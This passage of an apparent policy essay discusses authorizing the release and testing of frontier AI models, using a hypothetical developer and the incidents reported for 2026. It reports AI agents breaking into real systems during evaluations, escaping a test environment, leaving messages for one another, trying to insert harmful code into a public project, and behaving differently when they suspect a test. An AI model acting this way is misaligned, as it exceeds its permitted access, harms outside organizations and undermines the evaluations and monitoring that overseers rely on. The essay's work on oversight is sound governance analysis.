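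The authorization expires after six months. If nobody has made a new decision by then, Larkfield must stop accepting new customers and close the less restricted version it offers security firms. The rest of the service shuts down 30 days later. As at OPM, nobody would believe a threat to shut everything down overnight. A halt to new sales is a more believable threat because Larkfield could survive it, and Larkfield would still want to avoid it.

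Some events force an earlier decision: further training, a new tool, the discovery of a serious way around the filters, the signer's departure, or an accident involving a similar model elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues suggest building in a margin for improvements in how people use a model and requiring a new safety case once that margin is used up. Outside news can matter as much. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

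### What the signer stands to gain and lose

Even a good package leaves the decision to someone with personal interests. Suppose the signer personally gains *g* from approving and personally loses *L* if there is a disaster, which has probability *p*. A purely self-interested signer approves when *g* exceeds the expected loss, *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is below *g*/*L*.

Suppose a cautious official gains 1 from approving and would lose 100 in a disaster. The official approves only if the chance of disaster is below 1 percent. An executive with revenue at stake gains 50 and would also lose 100, so the executive approves at any chance below 50 percent. If the signer would also lose *d* by refusing or delaying, the threshold rises to (*g* + *d*)/*L*, where *g* is the gain from approving and *L* is the loss in a disaster.

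| Invented situation | Official approves below | Executive approves below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1% | 50% |
| Refusal or delay costs the signer 4 | 5% | 54% |
| A disaster costs the signer 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.1% | 5% |
| The signer takes the blame for only one disaster in ten | 10% | Any probability |

When delay counts against them, the official becomes five times as tolerant of risk, while the executive hardly changes. Congress's new deadlines for military officials might therefore speed up their decisions, but similar deadlines would do little at an AI company, where delay is already expensive. A larger penalty makes the executive more careful, but it would have to reach 5,000 to lower the executive's risk tolerance to 1 percent. With a penalty that large, the official would approve almost nothing.

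The bottom row is the best argument for a named signature. If responsibility is so vague that anyone is rarely blamed, the executive's expected loss is too small to matter. A signature makes the right person more likely to be blamed, which has the same effect in this model as a larger penalty.

The formula leaves out the harm to anyone but the signer. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might harm the signer little more than one that killed ten, because the signer can lose only their own career and fortune. The signer also estimates *p*, and a signer who wants to approve can keep the estimate low by not asking questions.

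Real executives don't always behave this way. OpenAI slowed down Astra in August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks. A selfish executive with a 50 percent threshold probably wouldn't have done that. OpenAI's leaders may care about the public, or may have thought that another incident so soon after the Hugging Face break-in would be ruinous. A delay of a few weeks is also a much smaller sacrifice than a refusal, and the decision in the threshold model is only yes or no.

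### What the assessor can't settle

The assessor of a federal website works from NIST's catalogue of controls, but no agreed equivalent exists for preventing misalignment. Safety engineers normally try to design a danger out of a product before they add guards or warnings. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers can't count on being able to do the same. Filtering the training data may keep a model from learning some complex science, but it seems to work less well at preventing simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language.

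Developers could build a catalogue from experience. During security tests in 2026, Claude models entered real companies' systems, and Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. It has now added one but expects other gaps to remain. NIST's list has the advantage that many of its controls deal with known kinds of attack on familiar technology.

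Test results are also hard to interpret, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench* to measure this ability, and warn that safety tests lose their validity if models behave differently in real use. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic later found significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. An outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

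It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some involving control of simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, and the model suspected half of all tests, an assessor would measure an unsafe rate of about 32 percent, while the rate in public use would be 39 percent. But the runs may have differed in other ways. Suspicion also did not always lead to caution, since one model decided that the test probably required it to carry out the dangerous instruction, and did so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a separate study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior.

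*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that developers need to specify which kind of awareness they have measured. Tern's assessor should do the same, and should not treat Tern's failure to mention being tested as proof that it was unaware of the test.

The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. In Anthropic's incidents, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, and some kept attacking real systems while insisting the systems were simulated, despite strong evidence otherwise. When Anthropic later recreated the worst case, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

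Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A signer who read only the first account would have underestimated the risk.

### Weights that nobody can recall

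An official who denies authorization to a running federal system can have it switched off. A model that runs only on its developer's computers can also be switched off, which is why Anthropic could take Fable and Mythos offline in June.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines. Larkfield could write an expiry date into the license for a downloadable version of Tern, but it couldn't enforce that date against a criminal in another country. User limits, monitoring and ongoing authorization would fail too. The signer would have to accept the risk permanently, including from training methods that nobody has invented yet. Stolen weights create the same problem, so Tern's package should cover the security of the weights even though Larkfield doesn't plan to publish them.

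Publishing weights lets outsiders study the model and lets companies use it without depending on the developer. A developer may argue that its release adds little danger because similar models are already available. This is sometimes true, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every company compares itself with the latest release, total risk can keep rising without any single step looking large. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this. The limit should be stricter for open weights than for a hosted model, because the signer can't correct a mistake later.

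### Who may accept risk for everyone else

People who never use Tern could suffer if a criminal used it to shut down a hospital. The official who authorizes a heating-benefits website also accepts risk for other people, but Congress created the program and can call the official to testify. Larkfield's chief executive answers to the company's board and investors.

Companies routinely expose strangers to danger without asking their permission. Trucking firms endanger pedestrians, for example, but legislators set speed limits and insurance requirements, and courts can make the firms compensate the people they injure. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A developer of frontier models has no comparable limit to meet, and it might be unable to pay for the worst harm it could cause.

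Google DeepMind has acknowledged part of this problem. The reviewers of its safety case quote it as saying that deciding whether a harm is severe "is the purview of society". They reply that a company still has to state what it means by the term, since society hasn't agreed on a definition. The reviewers had to choose their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Both points are reasonable, but a company that has to define severe harm for itself is also deciding how much harm other people may face.

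A government signer would have a better claim to decide for the public and wouldn't earn revenue from the launch. The government could also consider the combined risk from all developers. If companies made 20 releases a year, each with an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 percent. Each company could think its own risk was small without anyone having accepted the total risk.

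The first objection to a government signer is the official's 1 percent threshold. Refusing a useful model can also hurt people who had no say, such as patients who would have benefited from research done with it. A government might favor a company that supplies its armed forces, or punish one that criticizes the president. Its technical staff can misjudge risk, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did in its own tests in July 2026. And an American official has no mandate from people in other countries, who would face many of the same dangers.

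The most promising arrangement divides the job between a public body and the company's chief executive. The public body would set the limits and could refuse a release, while the chief executive would certify that the model met them and remain responsible if the certificate was false. Nobody can yet show that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 10 million, so the early limits would have to cover things an assessor can measure, such as how often people get past the filters. Meeting such limits would be weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft certificate, and the public body should say so.

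### When the tests themselves do harm

Sign-off at release would have come too late for the most worrying incidents of 2026, which happened while companies and their assessors were still testing the models. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release decision would have covered it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model either.

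Anthropic found four incidents, the earliest from January, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened in test environments that came from the same outside partner and had internet access by mistake. Meta disclosed a similar case, also after an outside tester's error, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, including an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence that these actions harmed anyone.

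A permission like the military's interim authorization to test might have helped, because an official would have had to read an assessor's report on the test environment and set an end date.

It would probably have made the most difference in Anthropic's cases. A competent assessor would have checked whether the environment was closed to the internet, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists that check among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it as it works (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These practices resemble the military's permission in most respects but don't include an official who accepts the remaining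 risk.

At AISI, an end date on the permission for open internet access might have mattered more than an assessor's report. Staff had judged this access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and AISI's *Incident Report* says they "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". They would have had to reconsider when the permission expired, although they might have renewed it, since open access was common practice among testers. AISI now requires a positive reason to allow open access.

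OpenAI's case is harder because its agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about, so an assessor could easily have approved the environment. But OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to suspicious activity by the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed.

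An authorization that named unexpected internet access as a reason to stop would not have let the staff on call decide whether to continue. Someone senior would have had to examine the warning and sign again before the tests resumed. That might have prevented the break-in, but only if the person who saw the warning had passed it on, which didn't happen in May.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's estimate may be optimistic, because the company had failed to monitor those tests and its staff improved the monitor after studying the incident.

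OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use. An official can't sign separately for every run when a laboratory carries out many thousands. One permission would have to cover a whole class of tests on a particular model, with software that stops any run in which the model goes outside the agreed limits. The Army's maximum of 18 months would be far too long, since a laboratory may train several stronger models in that time.

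Even a permission to test can come too late. OpenAI's agents first left a message for one another on May 12, during training, weeks before the security tests that led to the break-in. The first authorization would therefore have to come before any training run in which a capable model can use tools. Larkfield would need one for Tern months before anyone wrote a release package, when its assessor could examine only earlier models and the training environment.
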